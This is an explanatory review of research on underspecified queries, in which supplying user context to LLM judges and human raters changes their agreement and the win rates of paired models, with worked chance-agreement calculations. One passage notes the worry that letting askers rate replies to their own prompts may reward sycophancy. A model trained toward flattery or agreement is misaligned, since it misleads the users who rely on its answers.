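# How added context changes rater agreement and win rates on underspecified queries

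## What raters must guess when a query is underspecified

An underspecified query leaves out information that the best answer depends on. For example, "Is coffee good for you?" doesn't include anything about the health of the person asking. Suppose a language model offers two answers. One describes antioxidants and mental alertness, while the other opens with caffeine's effect on blood pressure and advises some people to cut down. The first is probably better for a healthy adult wondering about a morning cup, but the second is better for someone with high blood pressure, who needs to know about the effect that the first answer omits.

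The coffee question comes from *Contextualized Evaluations* (Malaviya, Chang and colleagues, 2024), which supplied the missing information and measured what changed. Context here means facts about the user or the request, beyond the query itself, that a rater, a model or both can see. A rater is a person or model that judges the answers. Without context, a rater has to imagine who is asking, and two careful raters can imagine different people. A later summary of the work for the Allen Institute for AI (Malaviya, Chang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example "Tell me about transformers", which could refer to a neural network, a film franchise or an electrical device. Even a rater who settles on the neural network doesn't know whether the asker is a researcher in the field or a student new to the subject.

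### From one verdict to a leaderboard or a reward

These guesses matter because evaluators and developers add up the judgments based on them. In the usual pairwise judgment, a rater sees one query with two answers and picks the better one, often with the option of a tie. A model's win rate against a rival is the share of queries on which raters prefer its answer. Human raters are slow and expensive, so many evaluations now use an LLM judge, a language model that reads the answers and gives the verdict. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) explains that evaluators normally check such a judge by how often it agrees with a single label combined from several human ratings. If the human raters were guessing, the judge scores better on this check when it makes the same guess.

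Leaderboards turn many verdicts into a ranking. On Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena), a public site where visitors compare anonymous models, the votes feed a Bradley-Terry model, according to Arena's *FAQ*. This statistical model gives each competitor a score *r* and sets the chance that A beats B at

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)).

Equal scores mean an even chance of winning, and a one-point lead means a chance of about 73%. Arena visitors typically vote on answers to their own questions, so they know who is asking and why. When a benchmark reuses those questions, strangers or an LLM judge rate the answers without that knowledge.

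Training uses the same formula, but the scores belong to individual answers instead of whole models. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) describe the standard method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Raters compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and developers fine-tune the language model to earn high scores from the reward model. Most providers still rely heavily on this method and disclose little about how they apply it, according to *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026). *Many Voices, One Reward* (2026) reviews several newer methods that score an answer against a written list of criteria. A list based on the query alone still relies on a guess about what the asker wanted.

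Suppose 70% of raters assume the coffee drinker asking is healthy and choose the answer about benefits, while 30% assume the asker is a patient and choose the warning. The Bradley-Terry scores that fit these votes differ by ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85, in favour of the benefits answer, and this gap is the same whoever is asking. If the query stated the asker's health, the data would support two gaps with opposite signs. Without that information, training pushes the model towards the benefits answer for everybody, or towards a third answer that mentions both and that few raters mind. This third answer is a generic answer, meant to be acceptable to many kinds of user. An answer written for one user's stated situation or purpose is a fitted answer.

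One remedy is to let the person who wrote the query rate the replies. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, lists this as an open question and credits the AI researcher John Schulman with inspiring it. The worry is that people who rate replies to their own prompts may reward sycophancy, such as agreement and flattery. Lambert also points out that the "chosen" answer in preference data is only better than the alternative shown, and both may be wrong.

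### How many benchmark queries leave something out

To measure how common underspecified queries are, Malaviya and colleagues sampled 3,580 queries from five datasets that developers use to compare language models. Chatbot Arena supplied 2,500 of them, so the results mostly reflect that site's users. The rest came from AlpacaEval (645), ExpertQA (300), KIWI (78) and MTBench (57). They drew up a set of query types by reading examples, then had OpenAI's GPT-4o label the queries. It labeled 76% as open-ended, 27% as closed-ended, 19% as subjective, 18% as incomplete and 2% as ambiguous. The shares add up to more than 100% because a query could have several labels. For example, "What is the best team in the league?" is incomplete because it doesn't specify the league, and subjective because people measure "best" differently.

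The 76% figure should be read narrowly, because GPT-4o's instructions defined open-ended queries as those that need a detailed response and have no single concise answer. A query can meet that definition even if raters can judge some replies without context. For example, "How do antibiotics work against bacteria?" has many good explanations, at many depths. An explanation that gets the mechanism wrong is worse for both a schoolchild and a doctor, so a rater who knows some biology can reject it without knowing who asked. The rater needs context to choose between two sound explanations that differ in depth or emphasis. The labels "incomplete" and "ambiguous" come closer to identifying queries whose replies can't be judged without context, and together they cover at most about 20% of the sample. Some subjective queries also belong in this group, though it is hard to say how many.

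Malaviya and colleagues also had GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro judge whether each query needed further context. All three agreed that 1,881 queries, or 53%, did. Requiring unanimity is fairly strict, but the prompt's wording was lenient. The models were first asked whether context "would be helpful" for giving a useful response, and only later did the prompt refer to context as required. It also counted preferences about length, formatting and citations as context, and included the antibiotics question as a worked example of a query that needs context. The study's main experiments used these 1,881 queries, so their results describe queries chosen because three models thought more information would improve the answer.

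Huang, Barlacchi and Pezzelle (2026), in *Who is the richest club in the championship?*, use a narrower definition, counting a question as underspecified only if a reader cannot fix its interpretation without additional context. Their LLM-based classifier labeled between 16% and more than 50% of the questions in several widely used question-answering datasets as underspecified. Language models did worse on those questions. Performance rose when the researchers rewrote them to be fully specified and left the reference answers unchanged, so part of the apparent model failure came from the wording of the questions. These percentages are not directly comparable with the Arena percentages because the datasets hold questions with reference answers, unlike the requests on Arena.

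Newer systems don't reliably fill the gaps either. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026) tested deep research agents, which search for sources and write long reports, on complete queries and on versions with details removed. Leaving out or obscuring a single key detail lowered the agents' scores on a large proportion of queries. Scores fell most when a limit on scope was missing or a technical term was made vague. Removing the user's preferences usually lowered scores less, and the drop was often not statistically significant. The scores measured how much of the needed material each report covered, which may partly explain why removing preferences had little effect.

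### Why raters disagree

If raters fill gaps with guesses, they should often disagree. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found frequent disagreement in the individual ratings behind two public preference datasets, whose prompts came mostly from real users' conversations. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs of answers, each compared by four people. HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 pairs, for which three to five people scored each answer's helpfulness from 1 to 5, and the study inferred preferences from the differences in score. A pair counted as diverging when raters disagreed about which answer was better, unless everyone reported a tie or only a slight preference. Preferences diverged on about 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs.

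The gap between the datasets may be partly due to the difference between choosing an answer and scoring it. The order reversed on a stricter test, which required some raters to significantly prefer one answer and others to significantly prefer the other, with 11% for MultiPref and 15% for HelpSteer2. Zhang and colleagues also measured agreement with a weighted Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance and penalises large disagreements more than small ones. On this scale, where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, MultiPref scored 0.27 and HelpSteer2 scored 0.39.

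The researchers then read samples of the diverging pairs and sorted the apparent causes into ten categories. A pair could have several causes, so the columns below add up to more than 100%.

| Apparent cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Task underspecification: the answers take different valid readings of the request | 20% | 22% |
| Verbosity | 38% | 44% |
| Format | 20% | 32% |
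| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Complexity, including the expertise an answer assumes | 10% | 10% |
| Refusal on grounds of safety | 16% | 0% |
| Refusal on grounds of the model's capabilities | 4% | 4% |
| One answer complies, the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
| Both answers refuse, in different ways | 20% | 0% |
| Errors and hallucinations in the answers | 14% | 24% |

These figures are rough. The authors built the categories on 100 pairs from each dataset, then three of them labelled 50 new pairs from each to test how consistently they applied the categories. Their agreement was moderate, with a kappa just under 0.6. With samples of 50 to 100 pairs, a share of 20% could easily be off by eight to eleven percentage points.

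Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement comes from individual predilections, and that treating it as random noise is a mistake. The evidence supports the second claim well. But "predilection" is too broad a term for studying what context can do, and it helps to distinguish between missing facts about the user, raters' own taste, and error.

The clearest example of missing facts is a HelpSteer2 prompt that tells the model to pretend to be a PostgreSQL server, a kind of database. One answer describes the server in the first person, and the other prints a command prompt and waits for input. Both are fair readings, and one more sentence from the user would show which one was intended. The right level of complexity often depends on missing facts too, although the paper classes complexity as style. For example, when someone who has overheard the phrase "Schrodinger's cat" asks what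 it means, how technical the answer should be depends on what that person already knows.

Context can directly supply missing facts, but it can't directly resolve disagreements caused by taste or error. One MultiPref prompt asks for a refried beans recipe in the style of "Jabberwocky", and raters split over two sets of nonsense verse. Knowing the asker's age or profession would do little to show which verse is funnier. Raters also disagree when one of them overlooks a false statement or treats it as trivial. A description of the user does not reveal whether a proposed algorithm works.

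Verbosity, the most frequent category in both datasets, can reflect either a rater's taste or a guess about what the user needs. Asked whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift, one model wrote 356 words and another wrote 53. A rater who chose the short answer may prefer short answers in general, or may have imagined the user standing in a shop. The label does not distinguish between these reasons. If the context states that the user wants two sentences, raters can judge length against that request instead of their own taste, and they may agree more often. The 20% and 22% for task underspecification therefore do not measure how much disagreement context could remove. That amount would be higher if complexity and some of the verbosity cases were included, and lower if the context left the competing interpretations open.

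Some disagreement comes from the answer form instead. Guerdan and colleagues separate the verdicts that a rater would accept on careful reflection from the single verdict that the form allows. For an item *i* they write

O_i = F_i (E_i θ_i*),

where θ_i* describes which sets of verdicts raters would consistently accept, E_i adds lapses of attention, F_i describes how raters pick one verdict from a set, and O_i is the spread of votes that an evaluator sees. Imagine that every rater finds both coffee answers reasonable, since each would suit some asker, and that nobody makes a mistake. If the form demands a winner and raters lean towards the first answer 60% of the time, the record shows a 60–40 split among people who hold the same view. A tie option removes some of this, provided that raters use it for "it depends" as well as for "equally good".

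Ghafouri and colleagues suggest that some ratings may express no preference at all. Decades of survey research show that people answer questions on which they have no opinion, and a rater who must score a routine greeting may do the same. Raters can also interpret the criterion differently. One may take "helpful" to mean informative and another may take it to mean emotionally supportive, and they may still disagree when given a full description of the user.

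All these kinds of disagreement tend to be hidden when a model does the judging. Zhang and colleagues found that an LLM judge named a winner on 73.8% of MultiPref's diverging pairs, almost exactly its rate on pairs where human raters agreed on a preference (73.1%). On HelpSteer2, it named a winner somewhat less often on diverging pairs (57.3%) than on agreed ones (64.6%). Conventional reward models were no better at flagging disputed pairs. A small gap between their scores for two responses predicted human disagreement slightly worse than chance.

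## How the 2024 study gave context to raters

Raters may disagree because each of them imagines a different asker. Malaviya and colleagues tested this by describing a single asker to all of them and checking whether their verdicts converged. They used the 1,881 benchmark queries that three models had all classified as needing more context. Collecting real background facts for that many queries would have been slow, so the researchers used language models to generate fictional ones.

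The invented facts are follow-up question-answer pairs, in which the user answers a clarifying question. For the coffee query, one question is whether the user has hypertension, and the answer is "yes". Models wrote both the questions and the answers in the study. An assistant in real use could ask the user for such facts or store them from earlier conversations.

### Writing the questions

The study used a single prompt to have GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro judge whether a query needed context and write up to ten follow-up questions, most important first, each with a set of short possible answers. Different answers to a question had to call for different responses to the query. The answers had to be ones a real user might give, and could not be uninformative choices such as "Other".

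In their later summary of the work, Malaviya and colleagues give examples of the follow-up questions and answers for the query "I am making pumpkin pie, can you help me?" One question is about dietary restrictions, with the options none, gluten-free, dairy-free or low sugar. Another is about how many servings the user plans to make, with the options small (3–6), medium (8–10) or large (12 or more).

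Both pie questions are about the user's situation, but many of the study's follow-up questions are about the kind of response the user wants. An answer to one of these, such as "use a numbered list", works much like an instruction, because the model doesn't have to infer what the user needs, as it would from "I am a beginner".

The prompt also required that each pair be easy to check against a candidate response, which favours facts with visible effects on the text. A rater can easily see whether a pie recipe uses wheat flour, but it is harder to tell whether the recipe suits a nervous first-time baker, which may matter just as much to the person asking.

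### Filtering and checking them

For each query, the researchers picked one model's list of questions at random. The same three models then marked each question as important or not, and the researchers kept only those that all three marked as important. The queries ended up with 9.32 follow-up pairs on average. Since no list could hold more than ten, this step removed at most about 7% of the questions. It was a fairly weak filter, since the three models included the one that had written the list.

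People were harder to satisfy. The researchers recruited 251 people through Prolific, a site that supplies paid study participants, to check the contexts for a random sample of 154 queries. For each query, three people gave yes-or-no verdicts on whether each question was important and whether its answer set was realistic, complete and diverse. The shares below are based on the majority verdicts.

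| What people judged | What it means | Share judged to pass |
|---|---|---:|
| Question is important | Its answer matters for responding to the query | about 76% |
| Answer set is realistic | A person could plausibly give any of the answers | about 90% |
| Answer set is complete | It covers enough of the possible answers | about 75% |
| Answer set is diverse | Each answer would call for a different response | about 80% |

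The researchers concluded from these results that they could rely on the generated contexts. That seems reasonable for realism, but the figure for importance gives weaker support. If the sample is typical, about two of the roughly nine questions attached to each query are ones that most people considered unimportant, and a rater who sees the context must still take them into account.

The answer sets in the pie example are realistic but incomplete. They include no serving size for someone baking for seven and no suitable dietary option for a vegan. These gaps do little harm to a comparison between two models, because both receive the same context. They matter more if the contexts are supposed to represent the range of people who might have typed the query.

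### Choosing one user

GPT-4o then picked one answer to each question to describe a single user. The answers were meant to be consistent with each other, because picking each one independently could produce an unlikely combination. For the antibiotics question, the prompt's sample answers include "No background" in biology and "Professional/medical use" as the purpose, which rarely apply to the same person.

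If GPT-4o chose "gluten-free" and "small" for the pie, every rater who saw context for this query would be judging for someone who wants a gluten-free pie for three to six people. The two pie questions allow twelve combinations of answers, and nine questions with four answers each would allow more than 260,000. The main experiment used one combination per query, so its results average over many queries with one invented user each. They don't show how the verdict on a single query would vary from user to user.

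The human check also came before this step, so people assessed the questions and answer sets but not the combination that GPT-4o selected. Even a plausible combination may not match the person who wrote the query. The real pie-maker, for example, may have had no dietary restrictions and 20 guests.

### Three settings

Context can reach the models that write the answers, the raters who judge them, or both. The study compared three arrangements.

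| Setting | Name in the study | Models see context | Raters see context |
|---|---|:---:|:---:|
| No context | NoCtxGen-NoCtxEval | no | no |
| Context to raters only | NoCtxGen-CtxEval | no | yes |
| Context to models and raters | CtxGen-CtxEval | yes | yes |

The setting with no context is the usual one for benchmarks. It can show which answer raters prefer when nobody knows who is asking. In the pie example, two models write recipes from the query alone, and raters choose between them by their own standards.

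When only the raters receive context, the models write from the query alone, but raters learn that the user needs a gluten-free pie for a small group. A recipe with a wheat crust then does worse because its model assumed the user could eat wheat. This setting can show which users a model's default answers suit, so Malaviya and colleagues call it "implicit context discovery."

When models and raters both receive the context, a model that suggests a wheat crust has failed to use information it was given. This setting can show how well a model adapts to a user described in the context, which is closer to testing instruction following or personalisation.

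When only the raters get context, the answers are written the same way as with no context, so a shift in the verdicts should come from the raters' side. When the models get the context too, the answers change while the raters' task stays the same. Comparing no context directly with context for both models and raters mixes the two changes.

The researchers did not test the remaining combination, in which models see the context but raters don't. It would have shown how raters judge answers tailored to context they can't see. For example, a gluten-free recipe might look oddly restrictive to a rater who sees only a request for help with a pumpkin pie.

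### The models and the judges

The researchers chose three pairs of models that stood next to each other on the Chatbot Arena leaderboard at the time:

- OpenAI's GPT-4o (3rd) and Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash (4th)
- Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet (5th) and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B (6th)
- Google's Gemma 2 27B (19th) and AI21 Labs' Jamba 1.5 Large (20th)

Models ranked next to each other on a leaderboard are likely to be closely matched, so a change in win rates can reverse their order more easily than it could reverse the order of a strong model and a weak one.

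Five LLM judges rated each pair. The pool had seven models, the six competitors and Alibaba's Qwen2-72B-Instruct, but the two competitors in a pair did not judge it. This exclusion was meant to prevent self-preference bias, the tendency of a language model to favour its own writing. The study did not exclude other models from the same company, so Gemma 2 helped to judge Gemini 1.5 Flash. Because each pair had a different panel, differences in agreement between pairs may partly reflect which models were judging.

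The researchers did not apply the same caution to writing the context. GPT-4o, one of the models being compared, wrote some of the follow-up questions, voted on all of them and picked every final answer. Claude 3.5 Sonnet also wrote and voted on questions. A model may more easily satisfy context that it helped write. The study doesn't test for this, and the concern is greatest for GPT-4o when the models receive the context.

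The study first appeared in November 2024, and Malaviya and colleagues published it in the journal *Transactions of the Association for Computational Linguistics* in August 2025. Its models were already getting old by then. That month, according to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, the company told developers that it would retire Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 28 October. By October 2026, Google had released Gemini 3.8 Flash. Researchers can repeat the procedure with any models, but the study measured effects only for the competing models and judges of 2024. Newer judges may make more or less use of the same context.

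### What the raters were told

For the human ratings, the researchers used 100 queries for each of three model pairs in each of three settings. Three people judged every item, for a total of 2,700 ratings. Five LLM judges rating all 1,881 queries across the three pairs and three settings would produce nearly 85,000 verdicts, so a small change is much easier to detect among the LLM judges than among people.

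The human raters also came from Prolific. They had to be fluent in English, with at least 500 earlier submissions and a 99% approval rate. Most lived in the United States or the United Kingdom. The software randomly assigned each rater a query and a setting, and randomly ordered the two answers. One person could judge up to three items. Raters could swap a query if they didn't know the topic, which probably made familiar topics more common in the sample.

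Before starting, every rater practised both with and without context and received feedback. Raters who then worked without context had therefore just practised checking answers against a user's stated needs. Some of that habit may have carried over, in which case the human results would understate the difference context makes to a rater who has never seen any.

Without context, human raters read the query and two answers, picked one or declared a tie, and explained why in two or three sentences. They were instructed on screen to go by their own perception of the answers' quality. The LLM judges received a similarly open prompt to choose the better response or declare a tie, with a brief justification.

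When given context, human raters also had to mark whether each answer satisfied each follow-up pair before giving an overall preference. If a pair said that the user wanted a detailed response, for example, they marked "yes" for a detailed answer and "no" for one that lacked detail. With about nine pairs and two answers, each item required roughly 19 decisions, including the overall preference. The study allowed seven minutes per item and paid $1.75, and it reports no extra time for items with context. Seven minutes would leave about 22 seconds per decision, including reading time.

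The screen then showed how many pairs each answer satisfied, to help the rater decide. Raters were told to base their overall preference on which answer incorporated more of the pairs and gave the most relevant and complete response to the query. In the pie example, a rater would mark both recipes for gluten, serving size and the other preferences, see the two totals, and then choose.

The LLM judges received nearly the same rule in their prompt. They had to check each follow-up answer against both responses, then choose the response that "incorporates more of the constraints from the context" and answers the query most relevantly and completely. Their justification had to mention which parts of the context the winner had handled better. But the required format put the verdict before the justification, so the judges, unlike the human raters, did not have to write out their checks before deciding.

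Neither group received a checking task or a counting rule in the setting without context, so only raters who learned about the user were told how to choose a winner. Two raters who count the same nine preferences have a reason to agree, even if they would prefer to bake different pies.

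## How much context changes agreement between raters

Context raised agreement between raters in all twelve comparisons that Malaviya and colleagues made. The gains were larger and clearer for LLM judges than for people, but they are hard to interpret because even raters who choose at random score quite high on the study's measure.

That measure is the agreement rate, the average share of raters who chose the most common verdict on an item. With three raters and a tie option, an item can score one of three values:

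- All three give the same verdict: 100%.
- Two agree and one differs: 67%.
- One picks the first answer, one picks the second and one calls a tie: 33%.

For example, if the raters were unanimous on half the items and split two to one on the other half, the score would be 83%. The table shows the study's results, with the gain over no context in brackets. Asterisks mark gains that were statistically significant at the 5% level.

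| Raters and models compared | No context | Context to raters only | Context to models and raters |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| **Three people** | | | |
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash | 70.7% | 75.0% (+4.3) | 76.0% (+5.3) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B | 66.0% | 71.3% (+5.3) | 74.7% (+8.7*) |
| Gemma 2 27B and Jamba 1.5 Large | 71.3% | 74.0% (+2.7) | 74.3% (+3.0) |
| **Five LLM judges** | | | |
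| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash | 68.0% | 78.3% (+10.3*) | 74.5% (+6.5*) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B | 64.0% | 74.6% (+10.6*) | 74.9% (+10.9*) |
| Gemma 2 27B and Jamba 1.5 Large | 73.2% | 81.0% (+7.8*) | 75.9% (+2.7*) |

Agreement between LLM judges rose by 2.7 to 10.9 points, and every gain was significant. Agreement between people rose by 2.7 to 8.7 points, but only one of the six gains was significant. Malaviya and colleagues later described a significant improvement of 3–10% for both human and AI evaluators in a summary for the Allen Institute for AI, but that claim is too strong for the human results.

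The lack of significance partly reflects the small human sample. Each human figure is based on 100 items, so a gain has to be about six points to be significant. The LLM judges rated 1,881 items, so a gain of 2.7 points was enough. Pooling the three model pairs gives a better estimate of agreement between people, which rose from 69.3% to 73.4% when only the raters saw context and to 75.0% when the models saw it too. If the 300 pooled items are independent, these gains of 4.1 and 5.7 points each have a margin of error of about 3.4 points. Context probably raised agreement between people, but the size of the effect is uncertain.

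The two versions of the paper contradict each other about ties. According to the journal version's caption, the main figures exclude ties, while the November 2024 version by Malaviya and colleagues labels the same figures as including them. The earlier label is almost certainly right. Three votes on each of 100 items make 300 votes, and every main human figure is a whole number of three-hundredths, allowing for rounding. For example, 70.67% is 212 out of 300. The alternative figures, such as 77.15%, mostly don't fit that pattern. They do fit a rule that drops an item when its most common verdict is a tie. (The versions also differ on one human result, for Gemma and Jamba with context to models and raters, which was 75.3% in the earlier paper.)

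### What random choice would score

Malaviya and colleagues don't report how raters would score if they ignored the answers and voted at random, but it is simple to work out. Suppose three raters each toss a coin to choose between two answers. There are eight equally likely sets of votes. Two are unanimous and six are two-to-one splits, so the expected agreement rate is

(2 × 100% + 6 × 66.7%) / 8 = 75%.

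If the raters choose at random among three equally likely verdicts, including a tie, there are 27 possible sets of votes. Three are unanimous, 18 are two-to-one and six are three-way splits:

(3 × 100% + 18 × 66.7% + 6 × 33.3%) / 27 = 63%.

Five raters voting at random score lower, because a large share of a larger group is less likely to agree by chance. With two possible verdicts, there are 32 sets of votes, of which two are unanimous, ten split four to one and 20 split three to two. On average, 68.75% of the raters choose the most common verdict. With three possible verdicts, there are 243 sets of votes and the average is 55.6%.

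| Raters | Random choice between two verdicts | Random choice among three verdicts | Observed without context |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Three people | 75% | 63% | 66–71% |
| Five LLM judges | 68.75% | 55.6% | 64–73% |

Without context, all three human agreement rates are below the rate that coin tosses would produce. Raters could also call a tie, which lowers the chance level, so the rates don't show that people agreed less than chance would predict. They do show that an agreement rate of 70% is weak evidence that raters shared a view of which answer was better. The table also shows that chance agreement depends on the number of raters, so the human and LLM figures are not directly comparable. An agreement rate of 70% is seven points above random choice among three verdicts for three people, and over 14 points above it for five LLM judges.

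The study's other results make it possible to recover how the people voted. For each pair, Malaviya and colleagues report how often each verdict won, leaving out items without a majority. For GPT-4o and Gemini without context, the shares were 40.24%, 48.78% and 10.98%. These match 33, 40 and 9 items out of 82, so the other 18 items must have been three-way splits. An average agreement of 70.67% then requires 30 unanimous items and 52 two-to-one splits. The same calculation for every pair and setting gives these totals:

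| Vote pattern among three people | No context | Context to raters only | Context to models and raters | Random, two verdicts | Random, three verdicts |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Unanimous | 26% | 31% | 36% | 25% | 11% |
| Two to one | 57% | 58% | 54% | 75% | 67% |
| Three-way split | 18% | 11% | 11% | 0% | 22% |

Without context, all three human raters agreed on about a quarter of the items. Giving context to both the models and the raters raised that to just over a third, so even in the best setting the raters disagreed on most items. Three-way splits became less common once the raters saw context.

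### How ties and stronger models change the chance level

Chance agreement also depends on how often raters use each verdict, and LLM judges almost stopped calling ties once they had context. On items comparing GPT-4o with Gemini, a tie was the winning verdict 7.9% of the time without context and 0.3% of the time when only the raters saw context.

Some of the 10.3-point gain in raw agreement that the study found for this pair probably came from the disappearance of ties. Suppose five judges called a tie in 8% of their individual votes and otherwise picked a model at random. Their agreement rate would be about 64%. If they stopped calling ties and kept picking at random, it would rise to nearly 69%, although they would be no better at telling the answers apart. That increase is about half of the gain the study found, but the exact share depends on how many individual votes were ties, which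 the study doesn't report.

For people, by contrast, context probably lowered the level of agreement expected by chance, so the raw gain may understate how much their agreement improved. On items comparing Claude with Llama, the share on which a tie won rose from 4% without context to 18% when only raters had context and 20% when the models had it too. More frequent ties lower chance agreement as long as ties remain the least common verdict.

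Other studies show that agreement can depend heavily on how ties are treated. *MindTailor* (2026) compared LLM judges on emotional-support replies. Two judges agreed on 66% to 76% of items when ties counted as a verdict, and on 82% to 91% of the items that neither judge called a tie. The paper also cites a 2023 study by Zheng and colleagues in which agreement between people was about 63% with ties and 81% without them. *LLMAdBench* (2026), which tested eight LLM judges on answers containing advertising, found that large differences in how often judges called ties changed both raw and chance-corrected agreement.

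Chance agreement also rises when one model is stronger than the other. Suppose one model usually writes better answers, and five judges each vote for it 80% of the time without reading anything. Their agreement rate would be 81%, higher than any rate in the study's main results. The study compares closely matched models, which limits this problem when nobody has context. But context can make a contest more one-sided, and then some of the rise in agreement may only reflect a shared preference for one model across all the items.

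An extreme case comes from *PairPref* (2026), a benchmark for when a model should use its memory of a user's preferences. Two people checked whether 400 requests were answerable. One accepted 397 and the other accepted 394. They agreed on 97.75% of the requests but never rejected the same one. This agreement was no better than chance, since they would be expected to agree on 97.77% if each had chosen which requests to reject at random.

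### Agreement corrected for chance

Cohen's kappa corrects for this by comparing observed agreement with the agreement expected from how often each rater uses each verdict:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

In the *PairPref* example, kappa is −0.01. Fleiss' kappa extends the idea to more than two raters. Its observed agreement is the share of rater pairs that gave the same verdict, so a two-to-one split scores one third instead of two thirds.

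Raw agreement can make a shared preference look stronger than it is. In *Asking for What Was Never Requested* (2026), two people judged possible next moves for an AI agent. They agreed on which of two moves was better for 67.9% of 56 items, but their chance-corrected agreement was only 0.24. They agreed about 88% of the time on whether a single move met a need the user had not stated, with chance-corrected agreement of about 0.76. *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026) reports a human majority share of 65.2% for judgments of persuasiveness, close to the lowest human rate in the 2024 study. Krippendorff's alpha, which also corrects for chance, was only 0.12.

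The November 2024 version of the study included Fleiss' kappa for the LLM judges, though these figures are missing from the journal version's tables:

| Models compared by LLM judges | No context | Context to raters only | Context to models and raters |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.25 | 0.47 | 0.38 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B | 0.17 | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| Gemma 2 27B and Jamba 1.5 Large | 0.37 | 0.52 | 0.42 |

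All six gains were significant. If these values are right, LLM judges agreed with each other more when they had context, even after correction for the loss of ties. Their agreement was still far from perfect, and the gain for Gemma and Jamba was small when the models also saw context.

The sizes of these kappas are doubtful, however, because they don't fit the agreement rates. For example, the agreement rate for GPT-4o and Gemini was 78.3% when only the raters saw the context. If five judges almost never call ties, pairwise agreement at this rate is highest when every item is either unanimous or split three to two. About 46% of the items would then be unanimous, and a random pair of judges would agree about 67.5% of the time. Since the two models won about equally often, agreement expected by chance is about 50%, so kappa can be at most about 0.35, but the paper reports 0.47. All six kappas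 with context exceed the limit calculated this way. Unless judges voted for ties much more often than ties won, the researchers must have calculated at least one of the two statistics differently from how they described it.

The study doesn't report kappa for human raters, but the recovered vote patterns put bounds on it. In the comparison of Claude and Llama without context, 18 items were unanimous, 62 were two-to-one and 20 were three-way splits. Depending on how the votes were divided among the verdicts, Fleiss' kappa is between about −0.10 and 0.08, so people who had to choose between the two models' answers without knowing the user agreed at roughly the chance level. When both models and raters had context, kappa for the same pair is between about 0.13 and 0.29, so chance-corrected agreement improved but remained low.

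### When one answer met more of the user's preferences

Human raters agreed most when one answer satisfied more of the follow-up question-answer pairs than the other. Malaviya and colleagues recalculated the human agreement rate for only those items:

| Models compared by people | Context to raters only | Context to models and raters |
|---|---:|---:|
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash | 82.4% | 81.4% |
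| Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B | 79.4% | 77.3% |
| Gemma 2 27B and Jamba 1.5 Large | 82.1% | 82.5% |

The researchers suggest that the follow-up pairs gave raters more objective grounds for choosing. But the instruction to favour the answer that incorporated more of the pairs could produce the same result. Even with both influences, at an agreement rate of about 82%, raters were not unanimous on roughly half of the items.

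The journal version compares these rates with a no-context row that appears to be a mistake. The table's title describes human judgments, but the row contains 68.03%, 64.00% and 73.22%, which are exactly the LLM judges' rates from the main results. The November 2024 version of the table did not have this row. The printed gains of 8.8 to 15.4 points are therefore differences between human agreement with context and LLM agreement without it. Using the human rates without context instead gives gains of 10.7 to 13.4 points.

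Even the corrected gains overstate the effect of context. The rates with context cover only items where one answer satisfied more pairs, while the rates without context cover all items. Some of the selected items may have had a clearly better answer that raters would have agreed on without context. A fair comparison would use the same items in both settings, but the study doesn't report one.

The number of preferences each answer met may also explain why LLM judges agreed less on two model pairs once the models saw context. When the models wrote without context, the two answers to a query differed by an average of 1.3 to 1.9 satisfied follow-up pairs, depending on the models. When the models had context, both answers satisfied more follow-up pairs and the average difference fell to about one, which can leave raters with less to separate the answers. Gemma and Jamba had the largest drop, from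 1.9 to 1.1, and the LLM judges' agreement on them fell from 81.0% to 75.9%.

### Evidence from newer judges

Two 2026 studies measured agreement among newer LLM judges that had information about a user, although neither repeats the 2024 experiment. *LLM-as-a-Judge for Contest-Style Human-AI Co-Creation* (Amin, Watanobe and colleagues, 2026) studied programs that people wrote with AI help during a programming contest. Four judges, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, estimated how likely the contest's system was to accept each of 517 submissions. The judges saw only the problem and the code in one condition, and also saw relevant parts of the participant's logs in another.

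The researchers split each judge's estimates at that judge's own median, so every judge placed about half of the submissions in the upper group. This kept expected agreement near 50% in every condition and avoided the problem ties cause in the 2024 results. Fleiss' kappa rose from 0.37 without the logs to 0.44 with them. The gain was 0.064, with a 95% interval from 0.0005 to 0.134, so it could be close to zero. Two judges would place a submission in the same half about 69% of the time without the logs and about 72% with them.

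Only the information about the participant changed between these conditions, so the gain cannot come from a new counting rule. The experiment shows that context can slightly raise agreement among newer judges when they already have a complete problem statement and are predicting an objective result. It doesn't measure the effect of context when the query leaves out what the user wants.

*From Feelings to Metrics* (Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues, 2026) came closer to the 2024 setup by having LLM judges compare two coding answers from the viewpoint of a described user, such as a beginner or an advanced developer. The judges were GPT-5.1 and two smaller models, but the researchers left GPT-5.1 out of some comparisons to save money. Pairs of judges agreed on 78% of items on average, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.39. The researchers note that kappa can be low despite high raw agreement when one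 model wins most of the comparisons.

The judges always knew about the user, so the study can't show whether that knowledge raised agreement. The answering models received either a standard coding prompt or one rewritten for the user. Agreement was similar in both cases, but slightly lower with the rewritten prompts.

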